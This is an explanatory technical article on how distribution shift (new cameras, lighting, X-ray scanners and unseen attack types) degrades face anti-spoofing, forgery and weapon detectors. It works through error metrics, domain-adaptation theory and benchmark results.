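# Distribution Shift in Computer-Vision Security Systems and the Limits of Cross-Domain Evaluation

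## Which security systems are meant, and in what ways can deployment differ from training?

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. Banks, border agencies, online platforms, airports and schools use computer-vision security systems to classify images as harmless or suspect. Developers train these classifiers on images from particular cameras, places and attacks, but the customer's cameras and lighting are different, and the attacks eventually change too. Error rates often rise sharply as a result. Researchers try to measure this rise before deployment through cross-domain evaluation, which usually means training on one dataset and testing on another.

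In this literature, a domain is one set of conditions under which images are produced: the camera, lighting, location, people and file processing. Papers usually treat each dataset as one domain. A model is trained on data from the source domain, then tested or deployed in the target domain.

### Three running cases

A bank that opens accounts online asks the customer for a photo of an identity document and a selfie, which software then checks. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into document validation, face recognition (matching the selfie to the document) and presentation attack detection (PAD). A presentation attack is a fake shown to a biometric camera. *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (Ming, Visani and colleagues, 2020) groups the common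 ones into photos, replayed videos and three-dimensional masks. Most are used to impersonate somebody, but some are used for obfuscation, where a person tries to avoid being recognised at all, for instance because he is on a watchlist.

A face PAD system takes an image or a short video and classifies it as an "attack" or "bona fide", the field's term for a genuine presentation. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) describe the consequences of errors in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a test of 82 algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A missed attack is a successful fraud, while a rejected bona fide user has to try again or have a member of staff review the case, which causes expense and frustration.

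Detectors of forged or generated media examine a picture or video file that someone has uploaded or submitted with an application, and decide whether it is bona fide or has been altered or synthesised. The forgeries closest to biometrics are face morphs, which blend the portraits of two people so that a passport carrying the morph may match both. *FD-MAD* (2026) proposes a morph detector and uses the same error measures as the PAD field. A missed forgery may put a false identity document into circulation or let a fabricated video pass as news. A false alarm discredits genuine footage or delays an honest applicant. Media forgery overlaps with the face case when an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a forged video straight into the identity-checking software. Specialists call this an injection attack and distinguish it from presentation attacks; Ngan and colleagues excluded it from their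 test.

Weapon detection covers two different kinds of installation. At an airport checkpoint, software checks X-ray images of bags for prohibited objects, and a screener opens any bag it flags. In a school corridor, software checks ordinary surveillance video for visible guns or knives. A miss can lead to deaths in either place, but a false alarm at the checkpoint causes a delay of a few minutes, whereas one from a corridor camera can send armed police towards somebody who is holding a harmless object. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 864,000 frames a day. If the software judged each frame separately, one false alarm per 100,000 frames would still mean eight or nine a day from that camera alone.

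### The joint distribution and how it can change

Write *x* for an input (a selfie, a video, an X-ray image) and *y* for its correct label, bona fide or attack, where "attack" also stands for a forged picture or a bag with a weapon in it. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of every combination of the two: how often a dim selfie of a live face turns up, how often a sharp picture of a printed portrait does. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

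*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the distribution of inputs regardless of label, *p*(*y*) the proportion of attacks, *p*(*y* | *x*) the probability of each label given a particular input, and *p*(*x* | *y*) the distribution of inputs with a given label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a work on text, classifies distribution shifts by which of these factors differs between source and target, and the scheme applies unchanged to images. The basic vocabulary is older. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in Quiñonero-Candela's *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) already has separate sections on covariate shift and prior probability shift, another name for label shift.

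**Covariate shift** means that *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates it with a classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. The cartoons look nothing like the training photos, but a cartoon cat is still labelled a cat. In face PAD, the usual cause is a change in camera or lighting. Howard and colleagues photographed paid volunteers, all of them genuine users, so the correct label was always "bona fide". They ran the pictures through nine commercial PAD systems whose vendors had set them to reject about 1% of bona fide users. They then fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated that a typical system that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 5.4% in low light.

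The condition that *p*(*y* | *x*) stays fixed is an idealisation. According to the same textbook chapter, covariate shift is the natural assumption where the input causes the label. In security, the label mostly causes the input, as when a printed photo in front of the lens produces the picture. A certain kind of blur may indicate a re-photographed print on one camera but not on a cheaper one. The definition holds well enough for pictures so clear that a careful human could label them on any camera.

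**Label shift** means that *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same: attacks look as they did, and so do bona fide inputs, but the proportion is different. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) traces it to the way people assemble training data, when they pick examples by label and ignore how common each label is in the population the model will serve. Security datasets are a clear instance. Ngan and colleagues used about 20,000 attack presentations and 21,000 bona fide ones, close to one for one, which is sensible in a test because it gives enough attacks to count. At an automated border gate, an example they give themselves, attacks may be rare. Bayes' rule shows what follows for a single picture:

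*p*(attack | *x*) / *p*(bona fide | *x*) = [*p*(attack) / *p*(bona fide)] × [*p*(*x* | attack) / *p*(*x* | bona fide)]

Under label shift, the proportion of attacks changes, but the distribution of images within each class stays the same. If half the images in a laboratory dataset are attacks, an ambiguous image is probably an attack. The same image captured at a border gate, where attacks are rare, probably shows an honest traveller.

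**Concept shift** is a change in the rule that determines the correct label for a given input. For example, Ngan and colleagues counted protective face masks as an attack type in their evasion task, where a person tries to hide his identity, but did not use them in the impersonation task. *Partial Attack Supervision and Regional Weighted Inference* (2021), which deals with PAD for people in masks, includes both masked and unmasked faces in its bona fide data. The same picture of a live person in a surgical mask is therefore an attack under one policy and bona fide under another. The second edition of the international standard for PAD tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (*Biometric presentation attack detection*, 2023), allows for this by defining a bona fide presentation as one made "in the fashion intended by the policy of the biometric system". An operator can thus cause concept shift just by changing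 the policy. Unlabelled pictures would not reveal the change, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that any remedy has to include further training that teaches the model the new rule, possibly through new labelled examples.

**New attack types** fit the scheme less well. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) formalizes a version of this problem with labels from 0 to *K*, where class *K* occurs only in the test data. The known classes look the same in training and test, although their proportions may differ. For a PAD system, class 0 could be live faces, class 1 printed photos, class 2 replayed videos, and class 3 silicone masks that were unavailable when the developers collected their data. Most detectors give only two answers, so the developer has to hope that the detector classifies the masks as an attack.

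With only two labels, the silicone mask is formally also a case of covariate shift, because its correct label was always "attack", but classifying it this way helps little. A standard correction for covariate shift weights each training image by its probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain. For images with zero probability in the source domain, this ratio is undefined and there are no training images to weight, so the data do not determine what the model will do with them.

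These changes usually occur together. For example, an airport might buy X-ray software trained on staged bags from one make of scanner, then use it on another make in winter, when bags are full of coats (covariate shift). Weapons were in a third of the staged bags but are in very few real ones (label shift). A new regulation permits small folding knives in the cabin (concept shift), and a passenger arrives with a firearm made largely of plastic, which the staged bags never contained (a new attack type). A method whose guarantee assumes only one of these shifts has no guarantee at this airport. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) notes that covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics have found either one alone insufficient for common adaptation tasks. The paper works with a broader class of shift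 that includes both.

### From a score to a decision

A detector of this kind outputs a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold *T* at or above which that number counts as an attack rather than "bona fide". Ngan and colleagues had each algorithm return a score from −1 (certainty that the image contains no attack) to +1 (certainty that it does). Raising *T* makes the system reject fewer genuine users but let more attacks through, and lowering it does the reverse.

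The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that score below *T*, so the system accepts them as bona fide. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide inputs that score at or above *T*, so the system rejects them as attacks. Researchers who work on forgeries and weapons mostly call these errors misses and false alarms. How to treat an image that the software fails to process is a policy choice. Ngan and colleagues counted every such failure as a detected attack, which raises BPCER when the image is bona fide.

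The right threshold depends on the price of each error and on how common attacks are. If a share π of all presentations are attacks, a missed attack costs *c*₁ and a wrongly rejected user costs *c*₂, then the expected cost per presentation is

π · *c*₁ · APCER(*T*) + (1 − π) · *c*₂ · BPCER(*T*)

For access to bank accounts, *c*₁ is large, and Ngan and colleagues suggest holding APCER down (they use 1%) and reporting the resulting BPCER. For border gates, which handle many presumably honest travellers, they suggest holding BPCER at 1% and reporting the resulting APCER. Label shift changes π. When attacks fall from half of all presentations to one in a thousand, the weight of a missed attack relative to a false rejection falls by a factor of about a thousand, and the threshold that minimised cost on the test set will generally no longer minimise it.

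An invented example makes the measures concrete. A tester fixes *T* in advance and presents 1,000 attacks and 1,000 live faces to a PAD system:

| Shown to the camera | Presentations | Accepted as bona fide | Rejected as attack | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 400 | 8 | 392 | 2% |
| Replayed video | 400 | 12 | 388 | 3% |
| Mask | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| All attacks together | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 8% |
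| Live face | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |

BPCER is 50/1,000, or 5%. APCER over all attacks together is 80/1,000, or 8%. The half total error rate (HTER) is the mean of the two, which is (8% + 5%)/2 = 6.5%.

HTER can be interpreted only alongside the threshold used to compute it. *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (2021) computed the threshold on the training database's development set (a portion of the data reserved for such settings) and applied it unchanged to a different database. This is roughly the position of a customer who installs a finished product. The equal error rate (EER) is the error at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal. Finding that threshold requires labelled attacks and bona fide inputs from the data under test, which a customer rarely has.

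AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not use a threshold. It measures how well the scores rank attacks above live faces. Pairing every attack in the table with every live face gives a million pairs, and AUC is the share in which the attack has the higher score, with ties counted as half. If dim light adds the same amount to every score, the ranking does not change, so AUC and EER stay the same, but BPCER at the old threshold may rise from 5% to 50%.

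The table also shows that an operator can't use the error rates to work out what share of alarms are real without knowing how common attacks are. In the test, the system flagged 970 presentations, and 920 of them, about 95%, were real attacks. Now suppose the same system is used at a gate where one presentation in 1,000 is an attack, with the same mix of attack types. Out of 100,000 presentations, it would catch 92 of 100 attacks but also stop 4,995 honest people, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real, even with APCER and BPCER unchanged. A guard who has seen a few hundred false alarms in a row may well stop taking them seriously, and neither rate measures that failure.

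### The worst attack type, and the opponent who finds it

Strictly speaking, the 8% in the table is not an APCER. ISO/IEC define the rate separately for each species of attack instrument, meaning a class of instruments made by a common production method, so the hypothetical system's APCERs are 2%, 3% and 30%. Papers do not always follow this definition. *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019), for example, bases its metrics on the ISO/IEC ones but divides by the total number of attack presentations.

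A pooled rate is an average weighted by the share of each attack type in the test, which the tester chooses. Here the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 3% + 0.2 × 30% = 8%. Had the tester presented 450 photos, 450 videos and 100 masks, the same system would have scored 5.25%. In deployment, attackers choose the mix. If they learn that masks work and all switch to them, the rate rises to 30%, the highest possible with these three types. The largest APCER over the attack types is therefore the only figure in the table that is an upper limit for any mix of the tested types.

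The standard illustrates this with two systems that face ten species of attack. System 1 detects 90% of all presentations and System 2 detects 85%, but System 1 detects every presentation from nine species and none from the tenth, while System 2 detects 85% from each. The standard ranks System 1 lower for a security analysis, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species gets in every time. The ranking reverses if the operator can keep the tenth species out, for example with a guard who would notice it. The standard therefore also provides for a worst-case APCER at a given attack potential, which is the rate for the most successful species available to an attacker with a particular level of knowledge, skill, budget and motivation.

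Gaps of this size occur in real products. In the test by Ngan and colleagues, the algorithm idrnd-001 missed none of the printed and replayed photos in the impersonation task but missed 42% of another attack type, which NIST chose not to describe. Its BPCER was 1% in both cases. An average miss rate across the two attack types would depend almost entirely on how many samples of each NIST had.

Security systems differ from ordinary vision systems because some of the distribution shift they face is deliberate. A self-driving car's camera may encounter a kind of snow that was missing from its training data, but nobody chose that snow to fool the system. Someone who wants to get past a face check or carry a gun past a camera chooses what the system receives, can try again after a failure, and can tell others what worked. The resulting shift is towards the inputs the model handles worst.

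Attackers also limit what a test can establish. ISO/IEC state that testers cannot assume error rates measured on one set of attack instruments apply to a different set, and that an APCER above zero proves only that the instrument can succeed, since a more skilled tester might get a higher figure. For fingerprint readers, the standard estimates that known materials and variations already yield tens of thousands of attack instrument species. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results would still not transfer to a new material. BPCER is easier to estimate because honest users do not adapt to defeat the system, so a tester who recruits enough of them, with the right phones and lighting, can use ordinary statistical methods. When there is no model of attacker skill, the standard considers it valid for a security evaluation to assume the worst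 case, in which every artefact is of the best possible quality.

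## Why does a change of camera, light or place degrade a detector?

Little evidence distinguishes a printed photo from a real face, and that evidence depends on the phone that films it. Feng, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing*, point out that developers build face recognition to tolerate changes in pose, lighting and blur, and that a photo of the right person may pass for the same reason. A presentation attack detection (PAD) system has to detect what face recognition ignores: the texture of paper or of a display, reflections, interference fringes, and the lack of depth in a flat picture.

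### Faint cues in a signal that the camera also shapes

Moiré fringes appear when a camera films a screen, because the screen's pixel grid and the sensor's do not line up. Suppose 1,000 columns of screen pixels fall on 950 columns of one phone's sensor. The grids go in and out of alignment 50 times across the picture, producing 50 fringes. On a second phone, where the same screen covers 1,200 sensor columns, there are 200 fringes. Many PAD systems then shrink the face before analysing it, and Feng and colleagues shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each fringe needs at least two columns, one light and one dark, so the 50 fringes remain visible in 224 columns but the 200 blur into an even grey. The detector therefore loses this evidence of the attack when the phone changes, even though the attack is the same.

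File compression does similar damage. JPEG saves space mainly by storing fine detail less exactly, including printer dots and the seams in forged pictures. A service that recompresses uploads can weaken these traces and add block-shaped ones to both genuine and forged pictures.

The same object can look brighter or darker on a different baggage scanner. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025), a comparison of ten detectors, explains that an object's brightness depends on its attenuation coefficient μ, the fraction of X-ray photons that a unit thickness of the material removes. This coefficient depends on the material's density and effective atomic number, and also on the beam's energy, which is a property of the machine. An object of thickness *t* lets through a share e^(−μ*t*) of the beam. If μ*t* is 1.0 for a bottle on one machine, 37% of the beam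 gets through. On a machine whose beam energy makes μ a fifth lower, 45% gets through, and the bottle looks brighter.

A detector therefore has to separate traces of the attack from traces of the capture, although both appear in the same pixels. Feng and colleagues make this distinction when they generate extra training images. Simulated hand tremor, low resolution and colour changes do not change the label, because they occur in both live and fake pictures, but adding printer dots, mirror-like reflections or moiré to a live face changes it to "attack". In practice, a tremor can smear the printer dots, and a lamp behind a customer with glasses can produce a reflection much like one from a glossy print.

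### Shortcut learning

Standard training searches for the model *f* with the lowest average error on the *n* training images:

minimise (1/*n*) · Σᵢ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

This formula rewards any feature that separates the two labels, even one that does so only because of how the data was collected. Relying on such a feature is called shortcut learning. In *Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn that a model trained on a mixture of face datasets can use the "easiest difference" between live and fake, such as resolution, blur or camera settings. In their example, the model compares live faces from low-resolution datasets with fakes from high-resolution ones.

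A hypothetical example shows why training would lead a model to rely on resolution. Suppose the training set has 1,000 live faces, 900 of them low-resolution, and 1,000 attacks, 900 of them high-resolution. Suppose also that skin texture correctly classifies 80% of the live faces and 80% of the attacks, regardless of resolution. A model that uses only texture would misclassify 20% of the images, while one that uses only resolution would misclassify 10%, so training to reduce errors favours the second model.

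Using texture as well as resolution doesn't help here. Among the high-resolution pictures with live-looking texture, 80 show live faces (80% of 100) and 180 show attacks (20% of 900), so 69% are attacks and the best guess is still "attack". Likewise, the best guess for a low-resolution picture with attack-looking texture is still "live". The best classifier for this training set therefore follows resolution every time, and a test on further pictures from the same datasets would confirm its 10% error rate.

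If a bank's customers all have modern phones, every picture is sharp and the model rejects every customer. If they all use old webcams, it accepts every attack. HTER is 50% in both cases, which is no better than chance, whereas the unused texture rule would still have an error rate of 20%. Real datasets are seldom this lopsided and networks combine many cues, so a detector usually loses only part of its accuracy.

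Developers can remove some shortcuts by hand. Feng and colleagues crop each frame to the face because background objects in the two datasets they use easily reveal the attacks. Cropping does not remove the effects of the camera's resolution, noise or colour balance, or a difference in file format between genuine and forged pictures.

X-ray developers face the same risk when they try to make their training data more realistic. *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats* (2020) combines scans in which inspectors have marked the threats by hand with unlabelled scans of ordinary baggage, which it assumes contain no threats. The paper warns that a network can learn to recognise which collection a scan comes from. The network could then lower its error by treating anything that looks like ordinary baggage as harmless, and so miss a gun in a passenger's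 bag. The paper proposes training the network so that it cannot easily tell the collections apart.

### When every score moves

A detector that has learned no shortcut can still fail on a new camera, because its scores can shift while its threshold stays fixed. Suppose bona fide scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and attack scores with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1, and the threshold is halfway between the means, at 1.5. Both error rates are then 6.7%, the share of a normal distribution more than 1.5 standard deviations above (or below) its mean.

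A new camera with a noisier sensor adds 1 to every score. The bona fide mean moves to 1, only half a standard deviation below the threshold, so BPCER rises to 30.9%. The attack mean moves to 4, and APCER falls to 0.6%. HTER is (30.9% + 0.6%)/2, or 15.7%. AUC stays at 98.3% because the shift doesn't change how the scores rank. The table adds two other cameras.

| Camera | Mean scores (bona fide, attack) | BPCER | APCER | HTER | AUC |
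|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 and 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 98.3% |
| Adds 1 to every score | 1 and 4 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 15.7% | 98.3% |
| Subtracts 1 from every score | −1 and 2 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 15.7% | 98.3% |
| Blurs half the difference away | 0 and 1.5 | 6.7% | 50.0% | 28.3% | 85.6% |

Changing the camera does not change the correct label of each picture, so *p*(*y* | *x*) from the previous section stays the same, but the probability of an attack given the score changes. If half the presentations are attacks, a score of 2 indicates an 82% probability of an attack on the original camera, but only 18% on the camera that adds 1. The threshold acts only on the score, so it treats both cases the same way.

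With the camera that adds 1, the detector rejects nearly a third of honest customers, so the operator would soon hear complaints. The camera that subtracts 1 gives the same HTER, but the detector accepts almost one attack in three and rejects fewer honest customers than before, so complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem. Moving the threshold by 1 corrects either shift if the operator knows its direction and size. No threshold corrects for the blurring camera, because the blur removes information that separated the classes. Even the best threshold, 0.75, gives 22.7% for both errors.

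Even modest shifts matter when the threshold lies far out in the tail of the bona fide scores. Howard and colleagues estimated that the error rate of commercial systems rose from 1.4% to 5.4% in low light. If the bona fide scores are roughly normal, that rise corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations.

### Importance weighting and the overlap it needs

Importance weighting is the statisticians' name for the covariate-shift correction in the previous section. If each source image has the weight

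*w*(*x*) = *p*_target(*x*) / *p*_source(*x*)

then the weighted average error on the source data equals, in expectation, the error on the target. Say a developer has 900 bright and 100 dim pictures, and a detector gets 2% of the bright ones and 20% of the dim ones wrong. Its error on this collection is 3.8%. At a bank where half the pictures are dim, the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for bright pictures and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for dim ones. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, which is what the bank will experience. A developer can also use the weights in training, so that mistakes on dim pictures cost more.

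The corrected result depends heavily on the 100 dim pictures. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the thousand weighted pictures are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. With only ten dim pictures, the effective sample size would be far smaller. If the source had no dim pictures, the method would fail, as it does for the silicone masks in the previous section, because every kind of picture that occurs in the target must also occur in the source.

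Pictures from two cameras may hardly overlap in this sense, because each sensor and its software leave their own pattern of noise, sharpening and colour in every frame. If a network can tell from a picture which camera took it, nearly all source pictures get weights close to zero, and there are no source pictures where the weights should be large. The scores overlap much better, since the original camera and the one that adds 1 produce mostly the same range. But the probability of an attack given the score differs between the two cameras, so weighting by score would violate the method's other condition.

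### The Ben-David bound

Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard theoretical answer to how bad things can get in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). For any detector *h* from a class *H* of possible detectors,

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(*h*) is the error on the target domain, which the developer wants to know, and ε_S(*h*) is the error on the source domain, which an ordinary test measures.

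The middle term is the divergence between the domains. Any two detectors in *H* disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The divergence *d* is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of detectors, so ½ *d* lies between 0 and 1. Estimating *d* requires images from both cameras but no labels. Differences between the domains that don't change how often any two detectors in *H* disagree, such as file time stamps that the software never reads, don't affect *d*.

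The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single detector in *H* can achieve. It is small if one detector could work well on both cameras. If the only clue means something different on each camera, as the blur in the previous section may, λ is large and more training on the source will not help. Calculating λ requires labelled attacks from the target domain, and anyone with enough of those can measure the target error directly instead of bounding it.

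The bound can be computed exactly for the shifted-score example. Let *H* contain only thresholds on the score, and let half the presentations be attacks. The source error is 6.7%. Two thresholds disagree on the scores between them, and the rate of disagreement differs between the two cameras by at most 19.5 percentage points, which is ½ *d*. The best single threshold for both cameras is 2, with an error of 9.1% on each, so λ is 18.1%. The upper bound on the target error is therefore 44%, while the actual error is 15.7%. The bound is this loose even though both distributions are known exactly and the class of detectors is very simple.

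The bound usually guarantees nothing for neural networks. If *H* is rich enough to contain two detectors that agree on everything from the old camera and disagree on everything from the new one, ½ *d* is 1 and the bound permits an error of 100%. The worst pair in *H* determines *d*, even if no sensible training procedure would produce that pair. The bound also covers only the average error over a fixed mix of presentations, and an attacker can change the mix.

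The decomposition still helps show what a remedy leaves out. Many methods try to reduce the divergence between training domains by making their features indistinguishable. Sun and colleagues object that the shift reappears in a test domain the model has never seen. A small divergence also does not help if the remaining features no longer separate live faces from fakes, because λ is then large.

### Baggage X-rays from different machines

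Scanning the same bags on several machines would isolate the effect of the equipment. The Endogenous Domain Shift (EDS) benchmark comes fairly close to this. *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study hardware differences that people usually do not notice. It has 14,219 images from three X-ray machines, with 31,654 objects in ten categories, from laptops and umbrellas to knives and lighters. According to Beihang University's *Object Detection Under X-ray Security Inspection Scenario*, the machines come from different manufacturers and have been in service for different lengths of time, and the researchers placed the objects at random in packages they had prepared. The standard protocol is to train on images from one machine and test on images from another, which gives six train-test pairs.

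The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence value. A box counts as correct if it names the right category and overlaps the true box enough, commonly by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Average precision is the share of boxes that are correct, averaged as the confidence threshold falls and the detector finds more of the objects. mAP is the mean of average precision over the categories. Like AUC, it does not change if a new machine adds the same amount to every confidence value, so a misplaced threshold alone cannot explain a fall in mAP.

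*ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) reports results for the six combinations, using a plain detector trained only on images from the source machine and an adaptation method, ALDI++, which also learns from unlabelled images from the target machine. The middle two columns both use an older image network, VGG-16, and the last column uses a newer one, ViTDet.

| Trained on → tested on | Source machine only | ALDI++, VGG-16 | ALDI++, ViTDet |
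|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 → 2 | 30.9 | 47.7 | 61.5 |
| Machine 1 → 3 | 42.0 | 59.7 | 76.1 |
| Machine 2 → 1 | 35.2 | 52.7 | 68.9 |
| Machine 2 → 3 | 45.8 | 61.1 | 79.4 |
| Machine 3 → 1 | 46.1 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Machine 3 → 2 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 71.9 |
| Average | 40.2 | 56.4 | 72.5 |

The size of the drop caused by the change of machine is unknown, because the paper has no score for a detector trained and tested on the same machine. The 16 points between the first two averages are the gain of ALDI++ over the plain detector, and the two differ in more than the use of target images. For instance, ALDI++ uses stronger image distortions during training. *Align and Distill* (2024) found such unequal comparisons throughout the field, and many adaptation methods did not beat the source-only model at all once it had the same architecture and training settings as the adapted one. The 16-point gain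 is also inconsistent with the scores that Heidari and colleagues give for each object category, which average 49.6 for the plain detector and 62.0 for ALDI++ with VGG-16, a gain of about 12 points.

The plain detector scored lowest on knives (16.5) and scissors (26.5), while it reached 87.4 on laptops and 85.2 on umbrellas. Part of this gap would appear on any scanner, because a thin blade seen edge-on is hard to find. But ALDI++ with the same network raised knives to 41.4 and scissors to 56.8 on the same test images, so a good part of the difficulty was avoidable. ALDI++ did worse than the plain detector on umbrellas, at 77.1.

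One difference between the machines is that objects generally appear larger in images from machine 1. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* counts an object as large if it covers more than 96 × 96 pixels. By that definition, 73% of the objects from machine 1 are large, but only 29% of those from machine 2. Training on machine 1 and testing on machine 2 therefore means moving from larger objects to smaller ones, and this combination has the lowest score in every column of the table. The reverse direction is difficult too, so size is probably not the whole explanation.

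The same work tested ten detectors with the EDS protocol and on five other X-ray datasets, where training and test images come from the same collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.416 to 0.653 on EDS, and none fell below 0.71 on any of the other five. The objects and packing also differ between the datasets, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the machine either. Three of the ten detectors were versions of YOLOv8, a general-purpose detector, with added modules designed for X-ray images. They scored lower than plain YOLOv8 on every dataset, and the gap was largest on EDS, between 0.10 and 0.13. One of these modules relies on edges and on the colours that scanners assign to materials. These cues may well vary with the machine, although the paper attributes the lower scores to a poor fit between the old modules and the newer detector.

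By contrast, an older test by Gaus and colleagues at Durham University found little loss when detectors were used across scanners with different geometry, resolution and material colours. The mAP was 0.87 across scanners, against 0.88 and 0.86 in their other tests, and the average precision for firearms across scanners was 0.94. But the tests covered only two or three categories of object, and a firearm is a dense piece of metal with a distinctive outline. The EDS categories include plastic bottles and lighters, which attenuate the beam far less. A change of scanner may have little effect on detection of the most recognisable objects but degrade detection of the rest considerably.

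Results from 2026 compare whole datasets, so bags, objects and labelling change along with the scanner. *OneFocus* (2026) reports that an existing X-ray model, STING-BEE, scores 46.5 mAP on the STCray dataset after training on STCray itself and 38.8 after training on a different collection, MMXray. The model and test set are the same in both cases. The paper's new model, trained without any STCray images, reaches 43.1, still below 46.5.

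*CRaFT-XDet* (2026) reports recall, the share of prohibited items that the detector finds, of 93.9% in its main test, 84.0% on the OPIXray dataset and 79.8% on HiXray, without retraining for either dataset. The share of missed items therefore rises from 6% to 16% and 20%, which the paper describes as graceful degradation. OPIXray consists mainly of knives, while HiXray has everyday items such as laptops and water bottles and no guns or knives, so some of the increase must come from the change in objects.

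### Phones and lighting

The OULU-NPU face dataset, from 2017, can be used to test detectors when mainly the capture conditions change. It has 4,950 videos of 55 people, filmed with the front cameras of six phones in three sessions that differ in lighting and background. The attacks were made with two printers and two displays. Each of the dataset's four protocols withholds something different from training, and Feng and colleagues (2025) compared their method with seven earlier ones on all four. The figures below are the mean of BPCER and the APCER for the worst attack type.

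| What is new in the test | Seven earlier methods | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting and background (one session of three) | 0.0–3.0% | 0.7% |
| Printer and display | 0.9–1.3% | 0.5% |
| Phone camera (one of six, in rotation) | 0.9–1.8% | 0.6% |
| All of these together | 2.3–7.6% | 2.5% |

A new phone or a new room alone degrades recent methods very little, but the test conditions are favourable. When the phone is new, the training data still cover five other phones, with the same printers and displays. A developer whose data come from a single camera lacks that variety. Feng and colleagues also set the threshold where the two error rates cross. If a tester finds that point on the test images, the threshold moves with the scores, and the result does not show the kind of shift that raised HTER from 6.7% to 15.7% in the worked example.

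Errors are several times higher when all the conditions change at once. Some of that may be due to smaller training sets, since each condition that the protocol holds back also removes videos from training. The result also varies a lot from phone to phone. The standard deviation over the six runs is 2.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the mean of 2.5%, so customers with some phones can face error rates well above the average.

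Feng and colleagues found some direct evidence for the mechanism under this hardest protocol. They used a vision transformer that processes a picture in twelve successive blocks, and took the score from different depths. Without any extra training images, the error was 15.3% using the final output and 8.8% using the eighth block. They attribute the difference to the later layers fitting the training data too closely, while the eighth block better balances local detail with the picture as a whole. Results again varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 8 percentage points for both figures.

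## Why are attack types absent from training so often missed?

A new camera changes how the traces of a known attack look, but a new type of attack may leave none of those traces. The training formula in the previous section adds up errors over the training images only. Two models that agree on those images therefore score equally well, even if one would accept every silicone mask and the other would reject every one. The network's structure and chance details of training determine which of the two a developer gets.

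### Confident errors far from the training data

Suppose a PAD system reduces each picture to two features, each scored from 0 to 10. The live faces in training all lie within 1 unit of (7, 5), and the printed photos lie around (3, 5). A two-class model separates them with a line halfway between, where the first feature equals 5, and classifies everything to the right of it as bona fide.

Suppose the model's log-odds for "bona fide" are 2 × (first feature − 5). A typical live face, with a first feature of 7, gets a probability of 98.2%. A silicone mask at (9, 9) resembles neither class but gets 99.97%, because it lies farther from the decision boundary than any live face in training. An operator who sends only low-confidence cases to staff for review would not send this mask.

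Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, formalized the problem in 2013. Open-set recognition means that classes absent from training can turn up in use, so the classifier has to be able to reject an input as unknown. They call the region far from any known data "open space" and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning its class of interest there. Their open-space risk measures how much of that region a classifier claims anyway:

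*R*_O(*f*) = ∫_O *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_S *f*(*x*) d*x*

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class of interest (for PAD, bona fide) and 0 elsewhere. *S* is a large ball that contains all the positive training examples, and *O* is the open space within it that the classifier labels positive.

If we use the 10-by-10 square in place of the ball, the two-class model accepts an area of 50. The live faces occupy a disc of area 3.1, so the open-space risk is (50 − 3.1)/50, or 94%. A circle of radius 1.5 around the live faces would accept an area of 7.1, reducing the risk to 56%, and would reject the mask.

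A circle of radius 1 would have no open-space risk, but it would reject any live face just outside it. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of open-space risk and a weighted error on the training data. Their method adds a second plane parallel to the first, so that the classifier accepts only the slab between them instead of everything on one side of the first. In the example, a slab between 6 and 8 on the first feature rejects the mask at (9, 9) but would accept one at (7, 9). Its open-space risk is still 84%.

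Open-space risk is mainly useful for showing what the usual training error leaves out. It does not measure the probability that an attack succeeds, because it weighs every point in the space equally, while attackers concentrate on the points where attacks succeed, and because its value depends on which features the developer measures.

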